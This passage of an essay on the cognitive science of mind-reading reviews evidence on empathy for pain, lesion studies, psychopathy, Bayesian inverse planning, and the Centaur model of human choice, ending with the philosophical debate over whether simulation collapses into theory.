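This shared activity is probably not specific to pain. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, point out that the same two areas were among the most frequently active in a survey of more than 3,500 brain-imaging studies of all kinds. These areas may respond to anything alarming or important. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) describes a more radical objection, that a region can be active during both kinds of pain but represent them with different patterns of activity.

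Krishnan and colleagues tested this with 28 people, who rated the pain they felt from three levels of painful heat, from 46 to 48°C, on an arm and a foot. Participants also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet, imagined the injuries happening to their own bodies, and rated that pain. The researchers already had a pattern of activity across the brain that had tracked people's own pain in earlier studies. They found another pattern that tracked the picture ratings, and tested it on people whose data they had not used to find it.

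The felt-pain pattern distinguished the highest level of heat from the lowest in every participant, but it distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest in only 32 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. The observed-pain pattern distinguished the injuries in every participant but the heat levels in only 64 percent, which was not significantly better than guessing. It included brain areas that people use to think about others' thoughts and intentions, such as the temporoparietal junction. The two patterns were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03).

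These results count strongly against the idea that observing pain is a weaker version of feeling it, especially since the participants were trying to imagine the injuries as their own. But the results do not rule out a smaller component that both experiences share. A pattern that predicts one kind of pain as accurately as possible may leave that component out, and a photograph of a stranger's foot may have less effect than a partner in the same room.

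### Losing a feeling and losing its recognition

Brain scans can show that people share an emotion when they recognize it in others, but not that recognition depends on sharing it. Goldman and Chandra Sripada therefore relied in 2005 on paired deficits, cases in which a person who has lost an emotion also cannot recognize it in others. If one mechanism does both jobs, damage to it should impair both, which is also the reasoning behind the test that Stich and Nichols suggested for decisions.

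In 2000, Andrew Calder and colleagues described NK, a man with damage to the left insula and nearby structures. He had trouble recognizing disgust in faces and voices, and his questionnaire answers suggested that he felt less disgust than others, though his fear and anger were normal.

A woman known as SM lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare disease. She could not recognize fear in faces, and she also seemed to feel very little of it. Researchers who took her to see live snakes and a haunted house found her curious and excited instead of frightened.

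In 2005, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found a different explanation for SM's difficulty recognizing fear. They showed her small patches of faces to see which parts she relied on, and she made almost no use of the eyes. She also hardly looked at the eyes when she saw a whole face. This matters especially for fear, because wide eyes are its clearest sign. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognized fear as well as other people did, but the improvement did not last once they stopped reminding her.

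SM had no amygdala when she recognized fear normally, so she could not have been using it to simulate fear. The amygdala probably helps both to produce fear and to direct people's gaze to the informative parts of a face. If so, the damage to SM's amygdala caused both her difficulty feeling fear and her difficulty recognizing it, and neither difficulty caused the other.

A simulationist could reply that SM was simulating fear in some other way. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues found that she panicked when they had her breathe air rich in carbon dioxide. But if she can simulate fear without an amygdala, then her earlier failure to recognize it is no longer evidence that recognition depends on simulation.

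NK's case is harder to explain in this way. He also had trouble with sounds of disgust, so looking at the wrong part of the face cannot fully explain his problem. Theory theorists can still say that the damage affected two neighboring mechanisms, one for feeling disgust and one for recognizing it. A single patient with damage to more than one structure cannot rule this out, and it would take many more such patients to make coincidence unlikely.

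### Recognizing what one cannot do or feel

Simulation theory is harder to defend if people can recognize a state without ever having had the ability they are supposed to reuse. One proposal is that people read faces by imitating them, either visibly or by preparing the same movements in the brain. In 2020 Gilles Vannuscorps, Michael Andres and Alfonso Caramazza tested 11 people with Moebius syndrome, who had been unable to move their faces since birth. Some had difficulty recognizing expressions, but others did as well as people without paralysis, even on demanding tests.

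People can therefore read faces well without imitating them. Imitation might still help, and some participants may have done worse because they couldn't imitate. But Moebius syndrome often affects eye movements and vision too, which could also explain their worse results. The participants could still feel emotions, and someone who cannot smile may still mirror happiness, so the experiment leaves open whether reading faces depends on mirroring feelings.

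In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. These participants judged how much pain a face expressed about as well as other people did. But when they watched videos of accidents in which the victims gave no sign of how they felt, their pain ratings were lower and more variable than other people's, and they were less upset. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher ratings.

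People do not need to have felt pain to recognize it in a face, though having felt it does seem to help them judge how much an injury hurts. Simulationists would say that the participants who had never felt pain could not simulate being burned or crushed. But those participants also had less information. Someone who has burned her hand knows how much a burn hurts, and she can remember this without feeling pain again.

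In 2009 Danziger and two colleagues scanned people who had never felt pain. Their anterior insula and cingulate cortex responded to other people's pain much as everyone else's do. Singer and colleagues had found the same areas active in women whose partners received shocks, and had taken this as a sign of shared pain. In Danziger's subjects, the activity must reflect something else, such as general distress.

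### Dulling one's own pain

Changing how much pain people feel tests more directly whether they use it to judge other people's pain. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) gave people an inactive pill described as a strong painkiller. The participants then received electric shocks and watched another person who appeared to receive them too. In an experiment with 102 people, those who had taken the pill felt less pain and reported less empathy for the other person's pain. They also showed less activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex.

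A second experiment, with 50 people, used naltrexone, a drug that stops a placebo from relieving pain by blocking the receptors for the body's own opioids. The drug also restored people's empathy, which the placebo had reduced. Rütgen and colleagues concluded that empathy for pain uses some of the same processes as pain itself.

However, a placebo works by changing what people believe, and those beliefs might directly affect how they judge others. Participants knew that the other person had not taken the pill, but if the shocks seemed mild to them, they may have assumed that the shocks were mild for everyone. Claus Lamm, who led the research, says in the University of Vienna's *Reducing our own pain is also reducing empathy for pain in others* that empathy can go wrong in this way because we judge others' feelings from our own perspective. A theory theorist could then explain the result as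 an inference from one's own experience, without mirroring.

The researchers also tested whether the effect was specific to pain. In another experiment, the placebo made unpleasant touch less unpleasant, both to feel and to watch someone else feel. Naltrexone did not reverse this, which suggests that a placebo dulls unpleasant feelings in general and has a separate effect on pain that depends on opioids.

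The effect does not seem to carry over to particular parts of the body. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, used a placebo to reduce pain in people's right hands and showed them pictures of other people's injured hands. The placebo did not reduce their empathy for injured right hands in particular. This fits the conclusion that people share how unpleasant a pain is, but not where it is or what it feels like. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) found more evidence of sensory sharing. In *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, they reported that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, a sensory area, when people saw others in pain. They had selected people who responded to placebos, so the result may not apply to everyone.

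Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to avoid the problem of beliefs by giving people naltrexone without telling them what it was, and saying that the pill would improve the brain scans. Each of the 35 participants took naltrexone in one session and an inactive pill in another. Naltrexone blocks the body's own pain relief, so the researchers expected it to make the shocks more painful.

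Instead, participants found the shocks less painful (p = 0.016) and were less distressed at seeing the other person receive them (p = 0.043). Their ratings of how much pain the other person was in did not change significantly. Braunstein and colleagues suggest that naltrexone affected participants' sharing of the other person's pain but not their recognition of it. This would explain why the placebo, which also changed people's beliefs, had affected both.

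The evidence for that distinction is weak. Ratings of the other person's pain also fell slightly, and not reliably less than people's ratings of their own pain (p = 0.077). The study was small, and a technical fault probably ruined the brain scans. Still, participants' own pain and their distress at another person's pain moved together, even when both moved in the wrong direction. It is hard to see how expectations about painkillers could explain this pattern, since the participants did not know they had taken anything that affected pain.

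Naltrexone may also affect recognition. *Pharmacological fMRI provides evidence for opioidergic modulation of discrimination* (Zhao, 2020) reported that the drug made people less sensitive to expressions of pain when they had to distinguish pain from disgust. Activity also increased in a face-processing area, perhaps because people were relying more on visual analysis to compensate. If that is right, opioids help people recognize pain in a face, but people can partly manage without them.

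### Psychopathy

Sharing people's feelings might matter more for caring about those people than for understanding them. Psychopathy is the obvious test, because people with the disorder are callous, feel little guilt and often harm others. *The anatomy of empathy* calls it perhaps the archetypal empathy disorder.

In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people as they watched films of one hand touching another, for example by stroking or hitting it. The participants first just watched, then watched again while trying to feel what the people in the films were feeling. Finally, experimenters touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to see which brain areas were active when the participants had the experiences themselves.

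When the offenders just watched the films, they showed less activity in these areas than the other participants. When the researchers asked them to feel with the people in the films, most of this difference disappeared. People with psychopathy therefore seem able to respond vicariously but often don't without a reason to. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* warns that this interpretation is somewhat speculative, because the only evidence is brain activity. The offenders may have followed the instruction by paying closer attention, without feeling much.

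Behavioral tests show a similar pattern. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks that explicitly require taking someone's perspective, but considerably worse on tasks that don't. In 2018 Lindsay Drayton and colleagues gave prisoners a version of the test in which people count discs in front of an avatar. The avatar's view interfered less with the answers of prisoners who scored high on psychopathy, although they could report that view when asked.

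Someone can understand other people without caring about them. The offenders' responses also suggest that sharing a feeling on request does not make a person care. We cannot tell how they felt during the scan, but they had evidently been able to produce such responses already, yet they had still harmed people. This is a reason to be cautious about proposals to make AI systems more honest by training them to represent themselves and others in the same way.

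People with psychopathy don't share others' feelings spontaneously, and their lack of concern may be the cause of this rather than the result. People pay more attention to those they care about, which may lead them to share those people's feelings more. In 2006 Singer and colleagues had people play a game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who didn't, and then watch both receive painful shocks. Men's brains responded much less to the unfair player's pain. These men had no general difficulty in sharing pain, so the weaker response probably reflected their dislike of the unfair player.

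### Where mirroring matters

The evidence that mirroring is necessary for understanding actions is weak. People understand speech they can't produce and movements they can't make. Mirroring may help someone judge the details of a skill she has herself, but her mirror neurons could also be active because she is preparing her own response.

Disgust is the best case for simulationists. The patient NK lost both the feeling of disgust and much of his ability to recognize it in faces and voices. Mirroring may be necessary for recognizing disgust normally, but the evidence comes from very few patients. For fear, the patient SM could recognize the emotion in faces normally once she was told to look at the eyes, which suggests that mirroring through the amygdala is at most incidental to reading a face.

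The evidence for mirroring pain depends on what a person is judging. People who have never felt pain can recognize it in a face, so recognizing it doesn't require mirroring. Having felt pain helps people estimate how much an injury hurts, though they may be remembering what they learned from it. The drug experiments are the best evidence that people's own pain systems also contribute when they see someone else in pain, but they show the effect on distress more clearly than on judgment.

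Someone born unable to feel pain has presumably learned to recognize other people's pain from how they look, what they say and what they do next. Everyone else could have learned it the same way. So even when a person feels another's pain, the feeling may be a reaction to recognizing that pain rather than the means of recognizing it.

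## Predicting people with a detached model

People who have never felt pain can still recognize it in a face, so some mind-reading must not rely on reuse. The alternative is a detached model, which does not use the predictor's own decision-making. For years, theory theorists described such models only in outline, but psychologists have since turned some of their ideas into computer programs and can compare the programs' numerical predictions with people's judgments.

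### Working backward from an action to a goal

Suppose you see a woman turn left at a junction, and you know she is going to either the café or the library. The café is two steps away by the left road and four by the right. The library is four steps away by the left road and two by the right. You would probably guess that she wants the café, because most people take the shorter way.

Inverse planning makes this guess exact. It starts from a model of how someone with a given goal would choose a road, and then asks which goal best explains the choice she made. The rule for this is Bayes' theorem, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

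P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely you thought each goal was before she moved. P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act as she did. Multiplying the two for each goal and scaling the results to add up to one gives the probability of each goal after you have seen her move.

P(actions | goal) has to come from a model of planning. A planner that always took the cheapest route would be too rigid, because people sometimes take the long way through carelessness or for reasons that an observer can't see. The usual solution is to make expensive actions unlikely but not impossible:

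P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the shorter road. If β is zero, she picks a road at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the shorter one.

With β = 1, if she is going to the café, the left road gets a weight of exp(−2), or 0.135, and the right road gets exp(−4), or 0.018, so she goes left with probability 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.018) = 0.88. If she is going to the library, she goes left with probability 0.12. If you thought the two goals equally likely beforehand, seeing her turn left raises the probability of the café from 0.5 to 0.88. But if you knew she visited the library three times as often as the café, the same turn would raise it from 0.25 to 0.71.

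Suppose a roadblock adds four steps to the left road. The café is now six steps away by the left road and four by the right, so the planning model's probability that someone going there will turn left falls from 0.88 to 0.12. A shortcut predictor, such as a table of how often people going to the café turned left on earlier trips, would still give 0.88 because it doesn't relate turns to distances. Without the roadblock, the table and the planning model give the same forecast, so you could not tell from the forecast which one produced it.

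The roadblock also changes what you should infer if she turns left anyway. The probability that she is going to the café is now 0.98, because someone going to the library would be walking eight steps instead of two. The table can't make this adjustment either. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presented this flexibility as a feature of inverse planning, which can predict what an agent will do in a new situation or when its constraints change.

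A table could include roadblocks if enough of them had occurred on earlier trips. The planning model can also fail if the woman hasn't heard about the roadblock. She will probably turn left as usual, and the table will then give the better forecast, because the planning model uses the observer's knowledge instead of hers.

### Aliens in mazes

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals this way. Sixteen people watched a dot, which the researchers described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three possible goals. The animation paused at various points, and people rated how likely each goal was.

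Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle, and others had a wall with a gap. When an alien walked around a wall with a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for the goal it could have reached more quickly by going through the gap. The same path around a solid wall did not make them think that goal less likely. People were evidently considering what the alien would have done if it had wanted something else, as inverse planning requires.

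The researchers compared inverse planning with a shortcut that assumed the alien was heading for whatever it had just moved toward. The best inverse-planning model had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, and the shortcut had a correlation of 0.96. The two differed mainly in a few cases where the latest steps fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favored one. In those cases, people rated the favored goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the shortcut rated them about the same.

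In a second experiment, people saw an alien's whole path and judged what its goal had been at an earlier point. Their judgments correlated at 0.95 with inverse planning and 0.91 with the shortcut. A third experiment separated the two models much more clearly. Twenty-three people watched an alien make up to four journeys and then predicted its route from a new starting point. If it had kept going out of its way to pass through the same spot, people expected it to do so again. Their predictions correlated at 0.96 with inverse planning and 0.54 with a version of the shortcut that the researchers had extended to handle the task. As with the roadblock, the shortcut did worst when predicting behavior in a new situation.

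However, different inverse-planning models best matched people's judgments in different experiments. A model in which aliens could change their goals did best in the first two, and one in which they could have an intermediate goal did best in the third. A model with a single fixed goal correlated with people's judgments at only 0.57 in the second experiment and about zero in the third. The researchers checked each model against data they had not used to fit it, so the good results do not come merely from trying several models. But inverse planning does not specify in advance which kinds of goals people will consider. Baker and colleagues suggest that people settle on whichever kind best explains everything they have seen the aliens do. Their calculations support this, since the model that best explained the aliens' paths in each experiment also best matched people's judgments.

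### Lunch from a truck that isn't there

In the 2009 model, every agent knows the layout of the maze, so the model cannot represent a woman who hasn't heard about a roadblock. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues added beliefs in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). Their model computes what an agent can see from his position, updates his beliefs to match, and predicts what someone with those beliefs and desires would probably do. It then runs this reasoning in reverse to infer the beliefs and desires from the agent's movements.

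In one of their scenarios, a hungry student leaves his office. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer one. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the farther spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he goes back to the Korean truck. People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The model produced the same inferences, although the Mexican truck never appears in the scene.

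Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knew where the trucks were had a correlation of 0.72 for desires but could not predict the belief ratings at all. A version in which walking took no effort also did badly on beliefs, at 0.10, which suggests people assume that the student wouldn't walk around a building without a reason.

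The researchers again included a shortcut that converted the student's movements toward and away from each spot directly into ratings. It did about as well as the full model on beliefs, with a correlation of 0.77, but considerably worse on desires, at 0.62. The researchers had also given it an advantage by fitting ten weights in it to people's ratings.

In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for lunch and had to infer where three food carts were. The same planning model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91. The shortcut needed 48 newly fitted weights and reached only 0.61. This is good evidence that people's judgments in these tasks depend on what someone with limited knowledge would reasonably do.

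Baker and colleagues left out five of the 78 scenarios in their first experiment because the student's path made no sense for a rational agent, so the correlations are little evidence of how people interpret irrational behavior. All the tasks also involved walking to a place, which people may plan much more sensibly than, say, their finances. The researchers suggest that people may expect others to be rational even where they aren't, and that this is why experiments on irrational choices are so surprising.

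If they are right, this counts in favor of detached models. The mug owners who underestimated the price they would ask misjudged their own irrational attachment to the mugs. Someone who predicts with a model of a rational planner should make this mistake, but someone who reuses her own decision-making should make it only if imagining that she owns a mug fails to produce the attachment, which Stich and Nichols thought possible.

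The experiments also don't establish that people go through the same steps as the program. Baker and colleagues claim only that people reach the conclusions that inverse planning would reach. The program considers every combination of beliefs and desires at once, which would take far too long in a complicated situation. People might instead work out what the student wants, use that to work out what he believes, and go back and forth between the two. The researchers also suggest that a neural network could learn from the model to produce its answers quickly without repeating its calculations.

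### A theory of planning or one's own planner

The programs are detached, since a computer running them has no actions of its own to plan. But people who make the same judgments might not be using a detached model. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum admitted this in their 2009 paper, although they had set out to formalize a theory of mind and Saxe had argued against simulation. They wrote that their results could mean either that people invert a theory of how rational agents plan or that people invert their own planning.

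On the first interpretation, you know that people tend to take the shorter road, and you use this to work out where the woman at the junction is going. On the second, you imagine wanting to get to the café, see which road you would take, and then do the same for the library. If you plan routes the way your theory predicts, both methods will give the same answer.

Baker and colleagues proposed to distinguish the two accounts by measuring how people plan their own routes and checking whether this predicts how they interpret other people's. Suppose your own choices are rather careless, with a β of 0.5, so you would take the left road to the café with probability 0.73. If you reuse your own planning to interpret others, seeing the woman turn left should make you only 73 percent confident that she wants the café. A careful person with a β of 2 should be 98 percent confident. If everyone relies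 on the same theory instead, your confidence should not depend on how you plan.

Even if the result were clear, theory theorists could reply that people may have based their theory of planning on their own habits. An experiment can avoid some of this difficulty by changing how people choose and then checking their predictions, as Stuchlý and colleagues did with gambles.

Gordon argues that people invert their own planning. He starts from an analogy that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum drew with vision. Computer graphics turns a description of a scene into an image, and vision is sometimes described as the reverse, in which the brain works out what scene would have produced the image it receives. Gordon says the brain is then inverting the process of producing a scene, not a theory of that process, so by analogy inverse planning should invert planning itself.

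The analogy with vision seems to favor the detached model. Light and surfaces produce the images that reach the eye, and the brain cannot reverse that process. If vision is inverse graphics, the brain must use a model of how scenes produce images. Planning is different because the brain already has a planner, which it could reuse to predict other people, but the comparison with vision gives no reason to think it does.

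Gordon's main argument is that simulation is economical, because a brain with a planner doesn't need a theory of planning as well. The saving is real if the theory has to be about as complicated as the planner. But a rough model may often be enough. The planning model at the junction needs only the lengths of the roads and a value for β, and the one in the food-truck experiments matched people's judgments fairly well with little more than distances, lines of sight and preferences.

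Reuse also has drawbacks. People don't stop acting while they interpret others' actions, so Gordon thinks the planner does both jobs at once. He cites evidence that watching someone else's movement interferes with one's own, especially when the other person is moving toward a visible goal, and he takes this to mean that the two jobs compete for the same resources. But the interference may arise in movement control rather than planning, or it could reflect the observer's preparation of her own response. If Gordon is right about its cause, the interference is also evidence against the claim that reuse is efficient. And the monkeys that Grabenhorst and colleagues studied seem to have a second mechanism despite the extra resources it requires.

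Gordon also argues from the way people take a shared world for granted. He thinks the brain saves effort in interpreting other people much as video compression saves space, usually by storing only what has changed since the previous frame. The brain starts with the facts that guide its own actions, without marking them as known to anyone in particular, and makes changes only when someone's behavior doesn't fit.

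If a man steps sideways on the pavement to avoid a puddle, you usually explain this by mentioning the puddle, not his belief that it was there. If he walks into the puddle while looking at his phone, you have to leave the puddle out of your planning on his behalf. To predict where Sally will look for her marble, you have to leave out the fact that it is in the box and also substitute the false claim that it is still in the basket. So treating someone as knowing a fact takes no extra work, treating him as ignorant of it takes some, and attributing a false belief takes more. Gordon uses this to explain why some people and animals can attribute knowledge but not belief, while none seem able to do the reverse.

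Saxe largely accepts this account of everyday explanation. In a 2020 message that Gordon quotes, she agrees that people mostly explain actions by citing facts, and mention mental states only as exceptions or corrections. She and Gordon still disagree about whether people need reuse to do this. Gordon says they do, because only a planner used for both oneself and others would carry its facts over automatically. In a theory, he says, the shared world would be an added assumption.

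But the 2009 planning model had a shared world from the start. It contained no beliefs, and its aliens acted on the layout of the maze as the observer saw it. The researchers later had to extend the model to represent an agent who was ignorant or mistaken, just as Gordon would expect. A detached model can therefore make knowledge easier to attribute than false belief, so evidence that people find knowledge easier to attribute doesn't favor reuse over a detached model.

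Gordon admits that the shared world works best among people who live in the same place and care about the same things. For most of human history, he says, people mainly had to deal with small groups like this. When they meet someone from a distant culture, they need to make many corrections, which requires knowing how that person differs from them. Theory theorists would say that their predictions then depend largely on this knowledge.

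### Folk psychology as a scientific model

Theory theory is compatible with the idea that people understand minds through a model instead of stored laws. In the early 2000s, the philosophers Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that folk psychology, the everyday understanding of minds, works like a scientific model. A physicist may study a frictionless pendulum, which does not exist, and then consider how closely a real one resembles it. On this view, people are familiar with an idealized agent that acts on its beliefs and desires, and they understand a real person by treating her as similar to that agent.

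This would explain why philosophers have had trouble writing down the laws of folk psychology. A person can be good at using a model without being able to state what is true of everything it applies to. She can also use the same model in different ways. She might think that her sister really has beliefs and desires much like those in the model, but apply it to a chess program only because it helps her predict the program's next move.

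Inverse planning fits this description well. A planner that calculates exp(−β × cost) at every corner can resemble pedestrians closely enough to be useful, though nobody supposes that pedestrians do this calculation themselves. But the model view leaves open what the model consists of. The airplane in the wind tunnel is a model too, and a simulationist could say that the idealized agent is the predictor's own mind running on pretend inputs.

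### Learning to predict from examples

Baker and his colleagues built planning into their programs. In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind instead tried to have a neural network learn how agents behave, in a project called Machine Theory of Mind. The network observed simple artificial agents moving around small grids. One part of it summarized what an agent had done on earlier occasions, another summarized what the agent had done so far on the current one, and a third used both summaries to predict the agent's next action.

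The researchers gave the network no rules about beliefs or desires, but it learned to predict what an agent would do when something moved an object the agent wanted. If the agent could not see the change, the network predicted that the agent would keep heading for the old location, as someone who passes the Sally-Anne test predicts of Sally. The network is an unusually clear example of a detached model that nobody designed by hand. It never had to move around a grid itself, so it had no decision-making of its own to reuse. The work is now mainly of historical interest, because language models can take such tests in ordinary prose.

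Learned predictors have trouble with agents they have no data about. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, proposes that a machine without evidence about someone should begin by simulating them with its own thinking, then update its model of them as it gains experience. Simulationists believe something similar about children. This approach would work best if the machine thought much as people do. Otherwise, it would begin with an egocentric error, treating people as if they thought the way it does.

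Cuzzolin also argues that understanding minds could help machines predict behavior in rare situations, such as the roadblock, where a system that relies on patterns in past behavior has few examples. But he acknowledges that unless a theory of minds is innate or someone supplies it, the machine has to learn it from the same limited experience.

### Centaur

In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur, a learned predictor on a much larger scale, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They had rewritten the experiments as text. A typical record explains that the participant has to choose between two slot machines, then lists each choice she made and the points she won.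 The researchers trained the model to predict only the choices, not the rest of the text.

The researchers tested Centaur on the records of a tenth of the participants, which they had kept out of its training. Centaur gave the choices these people made a typical probability of about 64 percent, compared with about 56 percent for Llama without the extra training and 57 percent for models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur did better than these specialized models in every experiment but one.

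Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from those in its training data. After training on a game in which people travel by spaceship to look for treasure, it could predict people's choices in a version with magic carpets. It also predicted choices in a game with three options, although the similar slot machine games in its training data had either two machines or more than three. It predicted people's answers to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, although the researchers had deliberately left that subject out of Centaur's training. A simple table of past choices could do none of this, but a more sophisticated shortcut might, so these results do not show whether Centaur works through people's reasoning.

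One test of Centaur as a mindreader used an experiment in which participants playing economic games had to predict the moves of either other people or an artificial agent. The participants were better at predicting people, and so was Centaur, which was right 64 percent of the time about people and 35 percent of the time about the artificial agent. Binz and colleagues count its failure with the artificial agent as a human-like trait. A simulationist might say that the participants did better with people because they could use their own minds as a guide. But familiarity could explain both results, since people have far more experience of other people than of artificial agents, and almost everything Centaur learned from was human behavior.

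### Whether Centaur thinks like the people it predicts

Binz and colleagues believe that models like Centaur can help psychologists find a unified theory of the mind. Their critics doubt that Centaur processes anything in a human way. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and removed information it should have needed. In one condition they deleted the instructions, leaving only the record of what each participant had seen and done. In another they deleted everything except the choices, so Centaur received only a series of letters. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time.

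Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the letters. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the tasks and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat their last choice. They cite a similar study by Xie and Zhu, who removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the specialized models.

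The misleading instructions are the weakest part of this evidence. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, not to follow instructions. If a record begins with an order to press J every time and then shows the participant repeatedly pressing I, a good predictor should infer that she is ignoring the order. Deleting the instructions is not decisive either, because Centaur could have inferred the task from the remaining text, which still describes the choices and their results.

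The series of letters is harder to explain away because nobody could work out from it what the participants were trying to achieve. On those two tasks, Centaur must have been using regularities in the choices themselves, so it can outperform a specialized model without representing anyone's reasons. But it did significantly better on every task when it had the full text, so it was not relying only on such regularities. Centaur may combine shortcuts with something more like a step-by-step model, as people may too.

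Musslick (2025) raises the separate question of whether Centaur can generate human behavior as well as predict it. In most of the tests, Centaur predicted each choice from a record of everything the participant had done before. A predictor with that record can do well by copying her recent habits, and an error on one choice does not affect the next. A model that generates a whole series of choices must build on its own earlier ones, so small errors can add up.

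Binz and colleagues tested this in a few tasks. In a game of choosing between two options, Centaur averaged 54 points when it played by itself, compared with 53 for people, and it explored the uncertain option about as much as they did. In another game, some people plan ahead and others mostly repeat what has worked before, and Centaur's simulated players varied in the same way. When Centaur plays by itself, its prediction of what a person would choose is also its own choice, which makes it harder to distinguish predicting a player from being one.

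Another critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, objects that nobody has tested Centaur severely enough on the effects that matter most to psychological theories. It also points out that Centaur lacks basic limits of the human mind, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when someone makes a simple change to an experiment or gives it absurd instructions. This is a serious problem for the claim that Centaur works as people do. A person remembering a list of digits must hold them in limited memory, whereas a language model can consult the whole text each time it makes a prediction. The model may have learned how often people forget without being prone to forget in the same way.

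The critique adds that a model can predict behaviour successfully without explaining it. In an example from Binz and colleagues' own work, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A second language model generated the hypothesis that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule was less accurate than Centaur, so the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted. In these, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. When the researchers changed the rule to weigh the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability together, it fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

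Centaur had helped Binz and colleagues find a better explanation, but it did not itself contain one that anybody could read. A short formula then predicted the same choices about as well as Centaur's network of 70 billion parameters, so predictive success does not show which of them, if either, works as the participants' minds do. The team also reports that Centaur's internal activity matches human brain activity better than Llama's does, but in one of their two comparisons the correlation rose by only 0.007. To find out whether Centaur works through a choice or goes straight to the likely answer, researchers would have to identify the steps inside it and test how disrupting those steps affects its predictions.

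## When a model of an agent does what the agent does

Suppose researchers looked inside Centaur and found steps that matched, one for one, the steps a person takes in choosing between two slot machines. They might say that Centaur applies an accurate theory of how people choose, or that it chooses as people do. It isn't obvious that these descriptions differ. Philosophers had the same difficulty with human mindreading, and some concluded that simulating a mind is the same as applying a theory of it.

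### Whether simulation collapses into theory

In 1987 Daniel Dennett argued that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. He saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which someone who thinks that no bridge can hold more than its own weight imagines a three-ton elephant on a two-ton bridge. She will imagine the bridge collapsing, whatever a real bridge would do, because the result comes entirely from her theory.

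Heal and Goldman replied that a person has a mind that works like other people's, whereas she has no bridge inside her to test. Frank Jackson answered in 1999 that she must then assume the other person is similar to her. He argued that this assumption comes from a general principle that people are psychologically alike, which means she has a theory after all.

Davies and Stone, in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse* (2001), stated such a principle. Roughly, if my mental life would be a certain way in certain circumstances, then, other things being equal, so would yours. Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, notes that many simulationists willingly accept this. Others can reject it by analogy with salt, which dissolves because of its molecular structure, without any knowledge of chemistry. Simulation may likewise work because people are alike, without the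 simulator believing that they are. Either answer seems good enough. The principle doesn't tell anyone what a particular person will do, so even a simulator who relies on it gets most of her prediction from her own mind.

A more serious threat comes from the question of what it takes to know a theory tacitly, since behaving as if one knew it can't be enough. Gareth Evans proposed an answer, which Davies developed, and Robins explains it with the example of reading aloud. Suppose two children pronounce "dancer", "delusional" and "doctrinarian" correctly. One has memorized each word separately. The other has a single internal state that makes her pronounce the first letter the same way in every word that begins with d. Only the second child tacitly knows the rule, and if she lost that state, she would get all the d-words wrong. On this account, a person tacitly knows a theory if her internal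 causal structure matches the theory's logical structure, with a separate part for each principle.

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, used a thought experiment to draw an awkward consequence from this account. Suppose you could unhook your heart and feed it pretend inputs. To predict what climbing three flights of stairs will do to another person's heart, you run the test without being aware of it, and the answer "120 beats per minute" comes to mind. The size, layout and muscle of your heart each affect your answers in their own way, so changing one of them would change a whole group of predictions, just as altering one axiom would in a written theory of hearts. On this account, you tacitly know a theory of the heart just by having a heart you can consult. Heal admits that this would be an unusual theory, since it could hardly be false and it is hard to make sense of your forgetting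 part of it. But if it counts as a theory, so does a mind running off-line to predict other minds.

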